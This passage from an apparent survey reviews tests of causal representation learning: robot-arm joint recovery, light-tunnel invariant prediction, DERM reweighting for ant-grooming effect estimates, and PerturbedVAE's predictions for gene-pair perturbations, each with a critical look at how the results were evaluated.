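| RoboPEPP | 5% (about 6,500) | 16° |
| RoboPEPP | 10% (about 13,000) | 13° |
| RoboPEPP | All | 4° |

The paper describes the method as comparable to RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels. This is slightly generous, because the method's error lies between RoboPEPP's errors with 1% and 5% of the labels, but it is still a good result for a method that trains without labels. Converting the learned variables into angles did take 1,000 labelled samples, although far fewer should be enough to fit a straight line for each joint.

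The second test used continuous video and violated many of the assumptions. Successive frames were strongly related, moving one joint disturbed the others slightly, and the network had up to 32 coordinates for six joints. The researchers reserved six coordinates for the block and penalised the network if the effects of interventions appeared in the others. With 32 coordinates, those six predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 without the penalty. However, the full set of 32 coordinates lost some information under the penalty, and its R² fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

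However, the interventions in this test targeted all six joints, so the block was the whole arm. The result shows that the penalty can gather information about the joints into chosen coordinates, but not that the method can separate the joints an intervention affects from those it leaves alone, which is the subject of the theorem. The video results also come from a single random start, and the method could not recover a joint that was hidden from the camera. Nobody tried the trained model on another robot, so this too is a test of recovery, not transfer.

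### Predicting in a changed light tunnel

Other experiments have used the light tunnel to test transfer. In *The Causal Chambers*, the researchers predicted the reading of a light sensor with ordinary regressions and then changed parts of the tunnel. The regression that used only the reading's causes, the three colours, had the most stable error. Regressions with extra inputs were more accurate under the original conditions but did worse when the researchers changed those inputs. The theory of invariant predictors implies this result, but the researchers chose the changes, so the experiment doesn't show how often such changes occur outside a laboratory. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) also uses the tunnel, with two environments for training and a third for testing. Both experiments use measured variables, so neither tests learned ones.

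### Measuring grooming in a new ant experiment

Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, applied a representation learned in one real experiment to another and checked the resulting causal conclusion. Biologists film ants to find out whether a treatment makes them groom each other more, and someone then has to record the grooming from the videos. The researchers trained networks on 44 annotated half-hour videos from one experiment, then used the networks to annotate a second experiment, ISTAnt, which had different treatments, lighting, nests and colour markings. People had already annotated ISTAnt, so the researchers could compare the effects estimated from the two sets of annotations. According to the human annotations, the treatment added about 20 seconds of grooming per video.

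An accurate network can still lead to a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose ants groom in 10% of treated clips and 8% of untreated ones. If a network misses a fifth of the treated clips that show grooming and makes no other mistakes, it will detect grooming in 8% of clips in both groups. With equal numbers of clips in each group, it labels 99% of them correctly, but the estimated effect is zero.

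This can happen if the network learns to recognise the experimental conditions and uses them to guess the outcome. For example, if one nest contained control ants that rarely groomed, the network might associate that nest's pen markings with an absence of grooming. Cadei and colleagues reduce this risk with a method they call DERM, which reweights the training data so that knowing the conditions no longer helps the network guess the outcome. Within each combination of treatment and other recorded conditions, moments with and without grooming get equal total weight. Combinations in which the outcome hardly varies get less weight.

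They tried five pretrained networks with each training method. Ordinary training consistently underestimated the effect or missed it. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation did better but sometimes failed, while DERM gave a valid estimate with all five networks. An estimate counted as valid if its confidence interval overlapped the one from human annotations by at least a third, which is a fairly loose standard.

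A simulation with coloured handwritten digits shows when the method fails. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect of colour on the digit's value when that effect is linear.

| New experiment | Ordinary training | Risk extrapolation | Invariant risk minimisation | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Milder shift | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
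| Harder shift | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

DERM requires the training data to include every possible outcome under each combination of conditions where the outcome varies, because reweighting cannot make up for missing outcomes. The harder shift makes this requirement difficult to meet. Users also cannot confirm that the method's assumptions hold in a new experiment without annotating some of its data.

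This does test transfer to a new setting, but DERM transfers only a way of measuring the outcome. The effect still comes from comparing treated and untreated ants in the new experiment. DERM resembles the eye-scan system that worked on a new scanner after its developers retrained the first stage, except that DERM needed no labels from the new setting. It doesn't recover a set of latent causal variables or a graph. Cadei and colleagues contrast their approach with most recent work in the field, which they think has concentrated on identifying every variable instead of answering a particular causal question.

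### New combinations of altered genes

Biologists can alter one or two genes in a cell and measure the resulting activity of about 19,000 genes. Testing every pair would take too many experiments, so a model that predicts the effect of altering a pair from the effects of altering single genes would be useful. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a causal model called PerturbedVAE on cells with single alterations and tested it on 112 pairs.

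Most of a cell's activity stays the same whichever gene biologists alter, so a network can reconstruct cells well without capturing the small part that changes. PerturbedVAE therefore has separate latent variables for the stable background and the response. A penalty makes the background variables match those of unaltered cells, and a causal graph connects the response variables.

Its root mean square error on unseen pairs was 0.447. Three simple methods (nearest neighbours, a penalised linear regression and a random forest) had errors between 0.489 and 0.493, and large networks pretrained on other cell data had errors between 0.498 and 0.613. In a comparison under a different protocol, four earlier causal representation methods had errors between 0.46 and 0.86.

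But an even simpler method, which adds up the changes that each gene causes on its own, had a slightly smaller error (0.442, compared with 0.449 for PerturbedVAE). Jiang and colleagues point out that the additive method had a negative R², while theirs scored 0.98. If both scores measured the same errors against the same data, the method with the smaller error would also have the higher R². The R² must therefore be calculated differently, and is a weak reason to prefer the causal model.

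The additive method's success suggests that most of these gene pairs interact very little. If so, the effects of single alterations are enough to predict a combination, as with the two drugs whose effects add up, and learning a causal graph adds little. PerturbedVAE might do better on pairs that interact strongly, but the average over all pairs does not show this. The learned graph includes several known relations, such as the gene TP73 influencing CDKN1A, which helps to stop cells dividing. Jiang and colleagues do not regard this as a full biological check, since nobody knows the true latent variables. The test measures transfer to new combinations of interventions within one dataset, not to another tissue or another patient's cells.
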